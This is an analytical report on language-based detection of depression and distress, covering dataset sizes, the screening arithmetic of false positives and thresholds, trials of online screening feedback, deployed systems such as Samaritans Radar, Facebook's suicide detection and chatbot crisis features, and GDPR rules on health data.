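For *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics*, Seabrook, Kern and colleagues (2018) collected status updates and depression ratings from 29 Facebook users and 49 Twitter users. On Facebook, people whose use of negative emotion words fluctuated more had more severe depression. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that removing authors and dates from posts, as in WellXplain, discards information relevant to depression.

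The CLPsych data are also small. According to *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data* (2025), the training set holds the timelines of 30 Reddit users, with 343 posts in all. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026) reports 199 annotated posts, or between six and seven per person. With so few people, a model could easily learn the habits of particular writers, and holding back some timelines to check for this leaves even fewer for training.

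The 2026 contest, organised by Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues (2026), describes each state in more detail. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, explains that a state is a combination of feeling, behaviour, thought and desire. Teams rated how strongly each adaptive or maladaptive state was present in a post, from 1 to 5, and summarised how a person's states developed around a moment of change. The training data again covered 30 people, and the CUNY team set aside ten of them for choosing its models.

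Unlike the wellness studies, these contests evaluate how well models can assess a person over time from many posts. But the scores come from annotators who read the posts, not from interviews with the writers, so the contests don't show whether a model can identify a clinical condition.

### Other platforms, languages and groups

A classifier that works for one group may fail for another, and the research covers a narrow range of people. Of the 136 articles that He and colleagues reviewed, 63 used Twitter, 39 Reddit, 16 the Chinese platform Weibo, and 16 a mixture of Reddit and Twitter. Most datasets were in English, and those in other languages were often smaller or less uniform. Researchers rarely tested their models on outside data. He and colleagues also raise gender bias as a concern in a study of anorexia, since a model can learn the stereotype of who has the condition.

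One error in Owen and colleagues' study shows how this can happen with a group that nobody thought to check. The comparison user whom two different models most confidently mistook for depressed, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.91, wrote mostly about God and Jesus. Religious discussion shares words such as "people", "life", "know" and "thing" with the depressed users' posts. One person can't establish a bias against religious writers, but a wellness classifier could easily have the same problem with the spiritual dimension. Its training examples connect talk of meaning and purpose with distress, and many people talk about meaning and purpose because their faith is important to them.

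Nobody can measure such differences on the wellness datasets, because none of them records a writer's age, sex, ethnicity, country or religion. This protects privacy, and the collectors probably could not have obtained the information from anonymous forums. But a classifier with an overall accuracy of 78% could be right 85% of the time for one group and 60% for another without anyone knowing.

Shakeel and colleagues made Holistix partly to address cultural differences. They cite research that found marked differences in how people from different cultures express mental distress on Reddit, and they hope that Australian data will lead to interventions suited to Australians. But all their training and test posts come from the same Australian forum, so they did not test whether a model trained on posts from elsewhere would do worse there.

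Researchers could test whether regional data matter by training one model on Australian posts and another on posts from a second country, then testing both models on both countries' posts. The same annotators would label all the posts under the same rules. If regional data matter, each model should do best on posts from its own country. The annotators should probably include Australians, who might read some of the posts differently from the Holistix team. That team worked in New Delhi and Hong Kong and took its guidelines from a neuropsychologist in Riyadh.

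### Counting posts instead of flagging people

The best argument for using these classifiers is that many of their errors matter less when the aim is to describe a group. The share of posts that a classifier assigns to a dimension depends on the true share in a simple way:

reported share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The false-positive rate is the share of other posts that wrongly get the label, or 1 minus specificity. Emotional posts in Holistix are a hard test, because MentalBERT found only 13 of 33 (a recall of 0.39). It also gave the label to 8 of the 180 other posts (a false-positive rate of 0.044). If the true share of emotional posts on a forum rose from 15% to 30%, the classifier would report a rise from 9.7% to 14.9%. Both numbers are wrong, but the increase is visible, and anyone who knows the two rates can rearrange the formula to recover the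 true shares:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the first figure, this gives (0.097 − 0.044) / (0.39 − 0.044), or 15%. A classifier that misses most emotional posts can therefore still measure how common they are, given enough posts. This estimate doesn't identify individuals, so no one receives an unwanted message because of a wrong label.

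The method fails if the classifier's error rates differ between the groups or periods that researchers want to compare. Suppose 30% of posts on a second forum are also emotional, but its members express sadness less directly, so the classifier's recall there is 0.25. The classifier would label 10.6% of posts as emotional, and the correction would raise this to about 18%. The second forum would then seem to have far fewer emotional posts than the first, and collecting more posts would reduce the random error but not this bias.

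*The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* analyses 2.6 billion tweets with a location in the United States, posted between 2013 and 2023. It uses a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, to rate each tweet on 46 aspects of flourishing, and it measures attitudes to migration and perceptions of corruption separately. A rating of "low" counts as −1, "medium" as 0.5 and "high" as 1. A county's score for each aspect is the average over the tweets in which that aspect appears, and its salience is the share of all tweets that mention it.

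The model labels single tweets fairly well but makes mistakes. The final version had an accuracy of 0.88 on tweets held back from training, but there were only about 92 of these, or 2% of the 4,581 labelled tweets. An earlier version, trained on about half of the labelled tweets, had an accuracy of 0.76 on the other 2,177. The human coders labelled tweets by rejecting wrong answers from a set of models' ratings, which may have made the labels resemble what models tend to produce.

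The makers then compared the index with other sources:

| Indicator from tweets | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | A separate sentiment score for the same tweets | 0.62 |
| Religious talk, by county | Share of residents in evangelical churches | 0.39 |
| Religious talk, by state | The same | 0.76 |
| Religious talk, by county | Share of residents in any church | 0.10 |
| Perceived corruption, by year | Transparency International's index, where higher means cleaner | −0.91 |

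The happiness comparison is weak evidence because both measures come from the same tweets. The corruption figure is striking, but it rests on about 11 yearly values, and any two series that change steadily over a decade will be strongly correlated. The religious comparison is better because church membership comes from an independent source. It also supports the argument for groups, since the match is much closer for states than for counties. But the result depends on which churches are counted, so the tweets measure one public style of talking about religion more than religion in general.

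In survey estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the share of adults who had at least 14 days of poor mental health in the past month rises by about 0.4 percentage points with each step toward the rural end of a nine-step scale. But expressions of depression in the tweets become slightly weaker as counties become more rural. Someone who used the tweets to map depression would direct help to the cities and pass over the rural counties that reported more distress.

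The index's developers suggest that stigma and poorer internet access keep rural people from expressing distress online. When they include rurality and the CDC figures in one statistical model, the tweet indicator rises with reported distress, as expected if this explanation is right. The model accounts for over 90% of the variation, but mostly through differences between years, so it doesn't show that the index ranks counties well. The developers describe the index as a measure of how inclined people are to express something in public, not as a measure of illness, and advise researchers to check it against independent sources.

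Work-related posts on a depression forum also measure what people express, but neither Garg nor Shakeel and colleagues compared them with a survey of working conditions or with unemployment figures.

In their review, He and colleagues conclude that using these models to monitor trends in communities is much easier to defend than using them to label individuals. The wellness classifiers would be most defensible for monitoring trends within a single forum. Garg suggests that moderators could use the dominant topics in a community to decide which resources to compile. If the share of posts about work on Beyond Blue rose from 10% to 15% in a few months, the organisation could add advice on redundancy and money without drawing any conclusion about a particular member or about Australia. MentalBERT suits this example because on Holistix it found 21 of the 23 vocational posts and mislabelled only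 four others as vocational. Moderators would need to label a fresh sample by hand every few months, because the classifier's recall could change as the forum's members and the way they write change.

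## What false positives and false negatives do in screening

An organisation that only counts posts can correct for its classifier's average errors, but in screening each error affects one person, who either gets attention they don't need or misses help they need. The numbers of false positives and false negatives depend on the classifier's error rates and on how common the condition is in the group.

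### How many flags are right

Suppose a program checks N people for depression. The base rate b is the share who have it, s is the program's sensitivity and c is its specificity. The program flags s × b × N people who are depressed and (1 − c) × (1 − b) × N people who aren't. The positive predictive value (PPV), another name for precision, is the share of these flags that are right:

PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

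The proportion of flagged people who are actually depressed depends on the base rate, but not on the number of people screened. The table below shows the results of a hypothetical program with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 for two groups of 10,000 people. In the first group, 5% are depressed, close to the worldwide figure for adults that Owen and colleagues cite. In the second, half are depressed, which might be true of a help forum.

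| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 500 | 5,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 4,000 |
| Missed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 950 | 500 |
| Rightly left alone | 8,550 | 4,500 |
| Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 30% | 89% |
| Share of unflagged people who are depressed | 1.2% | 18% |

In the general population, seven flags in ten are wrong, although the program clears 90% of the people who are not depressed. These people outnumber those with depression 19 to 1, so the 10% who are wrongly flagged outnumber the actual cases. On the forum, most flags are right, but nearly one unflagged person in five is depressed, so a moderator there could not assume that someone without a flag is well.

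Odds give the same result more quickly. The odds that a flagged person is depressed are the odds before the test multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, s / (1 − c), which here is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. Odds of 1 to 19 become 8 to 19, a probability of 30%, and odds of 1 to 1 become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

A likelihood ratio of 8 is realistic for this field. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies, most of which used health records rather than posts, and found average likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9, depending on the outcome and the type of study. It also calculated how often flags would be right at a ratio of 10. In the general population, where suicide kills about one person in 10,000 a year, only 0.1% of flags would be right. Among patients discharged after treatment for self-harm,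 2% of whom die by suicide within a year, 17% of flags would be right.

Many studies test on samples in which about half the people are cases, which hides this problem. Spittal and colleagues include a study of 600 children treated in emergency departments, 47% of whom had harmed themselves. The study's algorithm had a sensitivity of 86%, a specificity of 92% and a PPV of 90%. If 1.5% of the group harmed themselves in a year, which is Spittal's figure for the general population, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 14%.

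### Choosing a threshold

Most screening tests produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to flag a person. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), the most common depression screener in general practice, asks how often nine symptoms have bothered a person in the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27, and the usual cut-off is 10.

Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, combined data on 44,503 people from 100 studies that had also used a diagnostic interview. In the 47 studies whose interviews came closest to a clinician's own assessment, sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85 at a cut-off of 10. The table applies the paper's figures for five cut-offs to 10,000 people, of whom 500 are depressed. The last column compares each cut-off with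 the one above it.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | PPV | Extra false alarms per extra case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 260 | 240 | 380 | 41% | – |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 375 | 125 | 950 | 28% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 425 | 75 | 1,425 | 23% | 10 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 460 | 40 | 2,470 | 16% | 30 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 490 | 10 | 4,465 | 10% | 67 |

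Each step down in the cut-off finds more cases, but with more false alarms for each extra case. Moving from 10 to 8 makes sense only if missing one depressed person is at least 30 times as bad as raising one false alarm. That might be true if a false alarm leads to a ten-minute conversation. It is less likely if every flag needs an hour with a psychologist, because finding 35 more cases would take 1,080 more hours that could have gone to treatment.

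The cut-off of 10 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to choose it on that basis. They want the choice to depend on the benefits and harms of correct and incorrect results, and therefore on local resources. Similarly, there is no special reason to set a classifier to flag posts when its probability of distress passes 0.5.

Even the PHQ-9's accuracy depends on what researchers compare it with. Its sensitivity at the same cut-off was only 0.64 against fully structured interviews, which people without clinical training can conduct. Negeri and colleagues explain that these interviews diagnose depression in a substantial number of people who don't have it, so the questionnaire appears to miss cases when it correctly screens those people as negative. Membership of a depression forum is a far cruder standard than any of these interviews.

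### Why nobody can calculate this for the wellness classifiers

The formula requires a specificity, which researchers can't calculate from the three wellness datasets because the datasets have no comparison group of people who are well. Researchers can calculate a specificity for one dimension against the others, but the "non-cases" are then people in some other kind of trouble.

Suppose a program's sensitivity were 0.80 and the base rate 5%. Its positive predictive value (PPV) would be 81% with a specificity of 0.99, 30% with 0.90, and 9% with 0.56. If the specificity hasn't been measured, the PPV could be any of these.

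Classifiers trained on WellXplain or Holistix label every post, so a screening program that treated any label as a flag would flag all 10,000 people. Its sensitivity would be 1, its specificity 0 and its PPV 5%, the same as the base rate. A MultiWD classifier could in principle leave someone unflagged, but nobody has published how often it would do so for ordinary writers.

The published F1 scores don't show how well the models would screen ordinary posts, because they measure how well the models sort posts among kinds of distress. On the Holistix test set, MentalBERT labelled 75 posts "social", including 58 of the 64 posts that belonged in that category, which gives an F1 of 0.83. If the test set also held 2,000 posts about recipes and football, and the model labelled one in 20 of those "social", it would have 100 more false positives and its F1 would fall to 0.49, although it would still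 find the same 58 posts.

The closest available evidence comes from Owen and colleagues' Reddit dataset, because it includes people with no reported diagnosis. MentalBERT's published sensitivity and precision allow a rough estimate of its specificity. The next table gives the estimates and applies them to 10,000 people at a base rate of 5%.

| Comparison users per depressed user | Sensitivity | Specificity (estimated) | Cases found | False alarms | PPV |
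|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 420 | 4,200 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 260 | 860 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 160 | 460 | 26% |

Adding comparison users to the training data made the model flag fewer people and miss more, much as raising a threshold would. The first row shows about the same sensitivity as the PHQ-9 at its usual cut-off, but three times as many false alarms. MentalBERT had an average of hundreds of posts per person, whereas the PHQ-9 needs nine answers.

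The comparison is inexact because the PHQ-9 figures concern current depression, while MentalBERT had to predict a diagnosis that people later reported on Reddit. Some comparison users may also have had depression they never mentioned. With only 70 depressed users, every figure in the table is uncertain, but the sample size alone cannot explain the gap in the first row.

### Three kinds of error

A system that finds people in distress and then sorts them by wellness dimension can make three kinds of error, and the wellness studies measure only one.

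| Error | Example | Likely result | Measured in the wellness studies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dimension | Someone in despair gets the label "vocational" | Advice that doesn't fit | Yes, by recall and F1 |
| Distress missed | The system passes over "I haven't left my room in days" | No reply | No |
| Distress imagined | The system flags a gamer who complains about losing | An unwanted message | No |

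Garg gives an example of a post that could cause the first error. The writer hates home, family and life, and is "crying at my desk with no real reason why". The correct label is "spiritual and emotional", but "family" could lead a classifier to choose "social", and "desk" could lead it to choose "vocational". Garg traces many disagreements to the overlap between the physical class and the spiritual and emotional one. Crying, for instance, is both physically tiring and a sign of distress. If a classifier labeled it "physical", the writer might receive tips on sleep.

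False negatives can begin with the annotation rules. Shakeel and colleagues told annotators to label implied meanings sparingly, and gave the example "I haven't left my room in days", which only implies isolation and inactivity. The rule keeps annotators from guessing, but it also leaves a model trained on their labels with fewer examples of people who understate their trouble, so the model can easily miss them.

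The errors in Owen and colleagues' study show how false positives and false negatives arise. MentalBERT gave a probability of 0.99 that one comparison user was depressed, though that user's posts were mostly about teams and rankings in an online game. A simpler classifier gave a probability of 0.98 that a depressed user was not depressed, after processing almost 56,000 of that user's words. Owen and colleagues think the good-natured tone of the posts caused this error. Three classifiers missed another depressed user, whose most distinctive words included "love", "Minnesota" and "Hawaii".

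The researchers picked these cases because they were the most confident mistakes, so they aren't typical, but they show that withholding uncertain predictions wouldn't remove the worst errors.

Labelling a post with the wrong dimension can do as much harm as missing a case if a forum uses the label to decide who replies first. The spiritual and emotional classes contain the most worrying language, such as "worthless" and having no "will to live", and MentalBERT detects them least often (a recall of 0.61 for the merged class in WellXplain, and 0.44 and 0.39 for the separate classes in Holistix).

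The recall of 0.44 for the spiritual class doesn't show how many suicidal posts the classifiers miss. In Holistix, the word "suicide" occurs only eight times in the spans that explain spiritual labels, so the test set probably contains one or two of these. A model with that recall could find every post that names suicide or miss them all. Anyone who wanted to use the labels for urgent cases would need a separate test set with a few hundred posts about suicide, including many that never use the word.

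### Whether screening helps

Official bodies disagree about whether to screen for depression, even with a well-tested questionnaire. In *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, recommends screening all adults and grades the recommendation B, for a moderate net benefit. The UK National Screening Committee and the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care did not recommend screening when Negeri and colleagues reviewed the question in 2021.

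The American recommendation applies only to adults who have no diagnosed mental disorder and no recognisable signs of depression, which excludes many people on a depression forum. Under it, everyone who screens positive should have a further assessment, and clinics need the staff to provide or arrange treatment. USPSTF warns that poor support and follow-up can lead to failed treatment or harm.

The panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for suicide risk. Spittal and colleagues judge machine-learning prediction too inaccurate for finding cases or deciding who gets treatment. Yet 38 of the 136 studies of social-media text that He and colleagues reviewed were about suicide or self-harm.

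The evidence for depression screening is strongest when the programme includes care. The review behind the American recommendation covered 173 studies and about 8.5 million people (Medical Xpress, 2022). Screening programmes reduced depression after 6 to 12 months, with an odds ratio of 0.60. If 20% of unscreened people were depressed by then, about 13% of screened people would be. This is the effect of whole programmes, which can include more than a questionnaire.

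A German trial called DISCOVER tested something closer to what a forum classifier could do, which is to send people an automated message. Its researchers recruited volunteers online for a study of stress and wellbeing, and 1,178 people who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 took part. None had received a diagnosis of depression or treatment for it in the past year. A computer randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

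- no feedback on their score;
- standard feedback, which said that they had significant symptoms, advised them to see a professional and linked to services;
- the same feedback tailored to their own symptoms and risk factors.

*Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?*, a later analysis of the trial, reports that the feedback neither reduced depression nor led to sufficient care. Lack of access is unlikely to be the whole reason, because German health insurance covers psychotherapy. Almost everyone who was due feedback opened it, and 62% of those who opened it downloaded a copy, but only a third clicked any of its links or pop-ups. An earlier trial by Batterham and colleagues also found no benefit from feedback alone.

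Forum users would have less reason to act on such a message than these volunteers, who had agreed to answer questions about their health. But a moderator who writes personally might persuade more people than an automatic page did, though DISCOVER didn't test that.

### What the errors do to people

DISCOVER also provides some of the best evidence on false alarms. In *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025) report that interviewers reached 820 of the participants by telephone soon after the screening. Of these, 306 (37%) did not meet the criteria for major depression, so their positive scores were false alarms and the PPV was 63%. If the PHQ-9 had its usual accuracy, about 23% of the people screened must have been depressed. That is far above the 5% in the worked example, so the volunteers for this study of stress were evidently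 not representative of the public.

Six months later, Sikorski and colleagues counted how many people with false-positive scores reported a diagnosis of depression or burnout, or treatment for depression. They give the rates as a share of everyone interviewed, under 5% for a diagnosis and under 9% for treatment, which makes them look small. Of the 306 people with false positives, about 11% reported a diagnosis and 21% reported treatment. Some of these people may have needed treatment for another condition, such as anxiety.

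The feedback doesn't seem to have caused this, because the rates were similar among people who received none. But the trial was too small to exclude a moderate effect. The rate of wrong diagnoses after standard feedback was 1.3 times the rate without feedback, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.9.

More worryingly, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent a month after the screening for 12.3% of people who received standard feedback and 6.4% of those who received none. The rate with tailored feedback was 8.1%, which was not significantly different from the rate with none. Sikorski and colleagues can't explain why only standard feedback would have this effect, but they suggest that receiving a result online could make people feel hopeless.

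The difference could plausibly be due to chance. The analysis included 16 comparisons with the no-feedback group without correcting for the number of tests, the measure was a single question, and the difference had disappeared by six months. Even so, a simple forum system would send a generic automatic message, so its designers should test the wording and check how people are doing afterwards.

Evidence on the emotional effects of screening is mixed. Feedback didn't make people significantly more worried about their symptoms, and in interviews six months later, only about 1% said taking part had harmed them. In other studies, some people described their online results as shocking or discouraging. False alarms in breast-cancer screening can also cause anxiety and distress. The USPSTF lists labelling and stigma among the possible harms of screening for suicide risk but says the evidence is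 limited. DISCOVER didn't measure stigma.

There is less evidence about false negatives. DISCOVER enrolled only people with positive scores, so it can't show whether a false negative discourages people from seeking help. A forum system would rarely tell users that they were fine, so false reassurance would more likely affect moderators, who might leave an unflagged post until later.

Depressed people who never post are a larger group of missed cases, and no recall figure includes them. If 20% of depressed people in a town wrote on a forum and the classifier found 80% of those, it would find 16% of the town's cases. The USPSTF estimates that doctors identify only about half of patients with major depression, and a classifier could identify the others only if they wrote about their troubles in public.

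### What human review can correct

Owen and colleagues advise against relying on such models to assess individuals without an expert, and Garg warns that even the best models make errors that would be careless in high-stakes settings. The usual answer is for a person to check the flags. In the 5% example, suppose that a moderator reads all 1,350 flagged cases, recognises 90% of the people who are depressed and clears 90% of those who aren't:

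| | Classifier alone | Classifier, then moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 400 | 360 |
| Cases missed | 100 | 140 |
| False alarms | 950 | 95 |
| PPV | 30% | 79% |

The moderator's review of the flags removes most of the false alarms. It can't recover any of the 100 missed cases, and it wrongly dismisses another 40 real cases.

The 90% figures are invented and probably optimistic, and they apply only if the moderator's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. A moderator who sees only the same sentence may misread it in the same way, or may defer to the label. A conversation or an interview helps more because it provides new information. None of the wellness studies compared moderators' decisions with and without a classifier's labels, so nobody knows how much the labels would help or mislead them.

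To find missed cases, someone has to read posts from people the classifier didn't flag. A random sample of 100 of these people would be enough to reveal a serious problem on a help forum where 18% of them are depressed. In the general population, where the figure is 1.2%, a sample of the same size would probably contain one case or none.

Another option is to give everyone some help. Spittal and colleagues recommend that every patient treated in hospital for self-harm receive a needs assessment, treatment for modifiable risks, and effective aftercare, whatever an algorithm predicts. A forum can't assess everyone, but it can put a crisis line number next to every post.

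## Detection tools in use and the rules that apply to them

None of the studies built on WellXplain, MultiWD or Holistix describes a clinic, forum or platform that uses a wellness-dimension classifier. Mohammadi and colleagues treat safe deployment as a longer-term goal. Liyanage and colleagues call the task "prescreening" and consider a human moderator necessary, but they tested their classifier only on stored posts.

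Organisations have used related programs on real people, but these look for suicide risk or acute distress rather than which area of a person's life is troubled.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British helpline charity, launched a free Twitter add-on called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. It searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "I hate myself", then emailed the subscriber a link to each match with advice on offering support. The phrases came from research at Cardiff University on social media and suicide, according to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016).

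Samaritans also cites a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of at-risk tweets and suicide rates. This supports counting such tweets across a population, but it doesn't show that a tweet with a listed phrase comes from someone in danger.

Samaritans Radar searched the tweets of people who had not signed up for it and had not been told about it. Samaritans argued that subscribers could see the tweets anyway. Critics replied that the program made them much more visible. Someone with few followers who tweets at 3 a.m. can reasonably expect almost nobody to notice, but Radar sent the tweet to a subscriber's inbox. A former Samaritans volunteer asked what would happen if a subscriber was a stalker. Others said they would have to censor themselves, which would also make a detector less useful, because it can't find distress that people no longer write about.

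Samaritans at first let only organisations exclude their tweets from Radar. It extended the opt-out to individuals after the complaints, but they had to know about Radar to use it. The charity argued that it was not legally responsible for the data and that, even if it were, the vital interests at stake would probably exempt it. It suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

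Samaritans' account of Radar's closure doesn't give the share of alerts that concerned someone who was struggling. Radar failed because of how it treated the people it monitored, so its closure doesn't show how well keyword lists work.

### Facebook's suicide-risk detection

Facebook introduced a much larger system in 2017 to find posts and live videos that might express suicidal thoughts. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reports over 100 wellness checks in a month, in which police or other first responders visit a person to see if they are safe.

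Keywords worked badly for finding suicidal posts on Facebook because people use the same words in different ways. Facebook (2018) gives the example of someone who has so much homework that they "just wanna kill myself". The company therefore trained a classifier on posts that users had reported and its reviewers had assessed. The first version split each post into short runs of words and gave more weight to those more common in suicidal posts. A similar classifier scored the comments, since "Tell me where you are" suggests more urgency than "I'm here for you". Another program combined these scores with details such as the time and day. Facebook later added neural networks.

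Facebook's suicide-prevention model at first flagged too many harmless posts to be useful to reviewers, according to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018). The negative examples had come from all of Facebook's non-suicidal posts, most of which look nothing like a suicidal one. The model improved when engineers used posts that worried users had reported but reviewers had judged safe. A screening tool built from the wellness datasets would need the same kind of examples, which they lack.

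A trained employee reviews each flagged post. If the employee thinks the writer may be at risk, Facebook shows the writer helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If danger seems imminent, the company may contact local authorities. By September 2018 this had led to over 1,000 wellness checks.

Facebook's statements don't give the system's sensitivity, specificity or precision, or say how many of the wellness checks found someone in danger. Meta's current page, *Suicide prevention*, describes much the same process, now on Instagram too, and states that wellness checks have saved lives, but it gives no error rates either.

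Advisory Board (2019), summarising a New York Times report, describes a woman whom police forced to go to hospital for screening after Facebook flagged her post, although she said she was not having suicidal thoughts. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019), the legal scholar Mason Marks warns of warrantless searches and violent confrontations with police, and argues that Facebook should do less of this monitoring. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*, calls the case for regulating the system like medicine "misguided and alarmist". The hospital case shows that a false alarm can cause serious harm, but not how often this happens. Facebook hasn't published the outcomes that would settle the disagreement.

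The researchers Ian Barnett and John Torous wrote in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that Facebook should follow the ethical standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent. Facebook replied that detecting posts that suggest suicide risk does not count as collecting health data, because the technology doesn't measure a person's overall suicide risk or mental health (both views reported in CBS News, *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*). But the system does estimate whether a person may be suicidal, and the company acts on that estimate.

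### Distress detection in chatbots

People make similar disclosures to chatbots in private. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It acknowledged that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.15% per user would produce the same estimate even if no users showed such signs.

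OpenAI writes in a footnote that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It gives neither recall nor precision for its detector. At that base rate, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, which are invented but optimistic figures, would wrongly flag about seven users for each one it flagged correctly. Detectors also miss cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* attributes most failures to block harmful content to a classifier that underestimated the content's severity.

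The error rates OpenAI publishes are for ChatGPT's replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader scored the October 2025 version of GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who judged replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, their kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54, and an uneven split would make it lower. Judging replies therefore seems harder than choosing a wellness dimension, for which the WellXplain students' kappa was 0.74.

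OpenAI already offered parents alerts about signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's account, and in May 2026 it extended alerts to adults' accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may contact that person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send a short alert with no extracts from the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not reflect what the user is experiencing.

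The feature avoids Radar's main fault because the user chooses who receives the alert. But it protects only people who have set it up. A reporter for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT didn't mention it to a new user. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may be reluctant to name anyone.

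OpenAI also lets ChatGPT use warning signs from earlier conversations, which it stores as short notes for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and 39% across separate ones. It doesn't give the rates before and after, so readers can't tell how many unsafe responses remain. Combining signs across conversations is the opposite of WellXplain's approach, which separates the fragments of a post.

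Anthropic uses a small classifier to scan conversations on Claude.ai. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction about suicide, the site shows a banner with helplines. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. Those figures measure the chatbot's responses, not the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic can set a low threshold for the classifier because a false alarm does little more than show a novelist an irrelevant banner.

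The next table compares the four systems. None of the organisations gives the sensitivity, specificity or precision of its detector in the statements cited above.

| System | Who chooses to use it | Who learns of a flag | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | A follower of the person monitored | The follower | An email with advice on offering support |
| Facebook | The company | Reviewers, sometimes police | Helpline numbers or a wellness check |
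| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | The user | The user, reviewers and the chosen contact | A short alert |
| Claude.ai's banner | The company | The user | A list of helplines |

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of how 25 models reply to 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the conversations and listed what a good reply to each should include. The best model met 88.4% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%.

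Models were better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of these replies still offered some route to human help. Every conversation in the benchmark concerns suicide or self-harm, so the benchmark, like the wellness datasets, can't measure false alarms.

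Chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways, according to Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that is developing shared guidance for such cases.

### Health data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers information about any identifiable person. Article 9 prohibits processing health data, including data about mental health, unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data counts as sensitive even if a sensitive fact can only be deduced from it (case C-184/20). A username from a depression forum with the label "emotional" would very probably count as sensitive data. Facebook's argument that it doesn't collect health data would be hard to defend under that ruling.

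The table lists the exceptions most relevant to a forum that wants to screen its members.

| Exception in Article 9 | Main condition | Would it cover screening? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The person clearly agrees to this specific use | Yes, for members who opt in |
| Vital interests | The person is physically or legally unable to consent | Rarely, since someone who is posting can usually answer a question |
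| Data the person has manifestly made public | The person deliberately made it available to everyone | Perhaps on an open forum, but not for posts limited to friends |
| Health or social care | A professional with a duty of secrecy is responsible | Perhaps in a clinic, but not on a forum run by volunteers |
| Scientific research | A legal basis and safeguards for the people concerned | For building a dataset, but not for contacting individuals |

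An exception lifts only the ban in Article 9. The forum would still need a general legal basis for processing the data, and would have to tell members what it was doing and assess the risks beforehand.

Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, which could include sending the police. Adding a human reviewer doesn't always avoid this rule. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if its recipients rely on it heavily. A moderator who always followed the classifier's label would create the same problem.

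Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues (2021) write in *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* that the EU has banned Facebook's algorithm mainly because of the GDPR's consent rules. They cite a newspaper report from November 2017 for the ban, but the GDPR did not apply until six months later, so no authority could yet have enforced it. New Atlas makes the more cautious claim that Facebook deployed the system in many countries but not in Europe.

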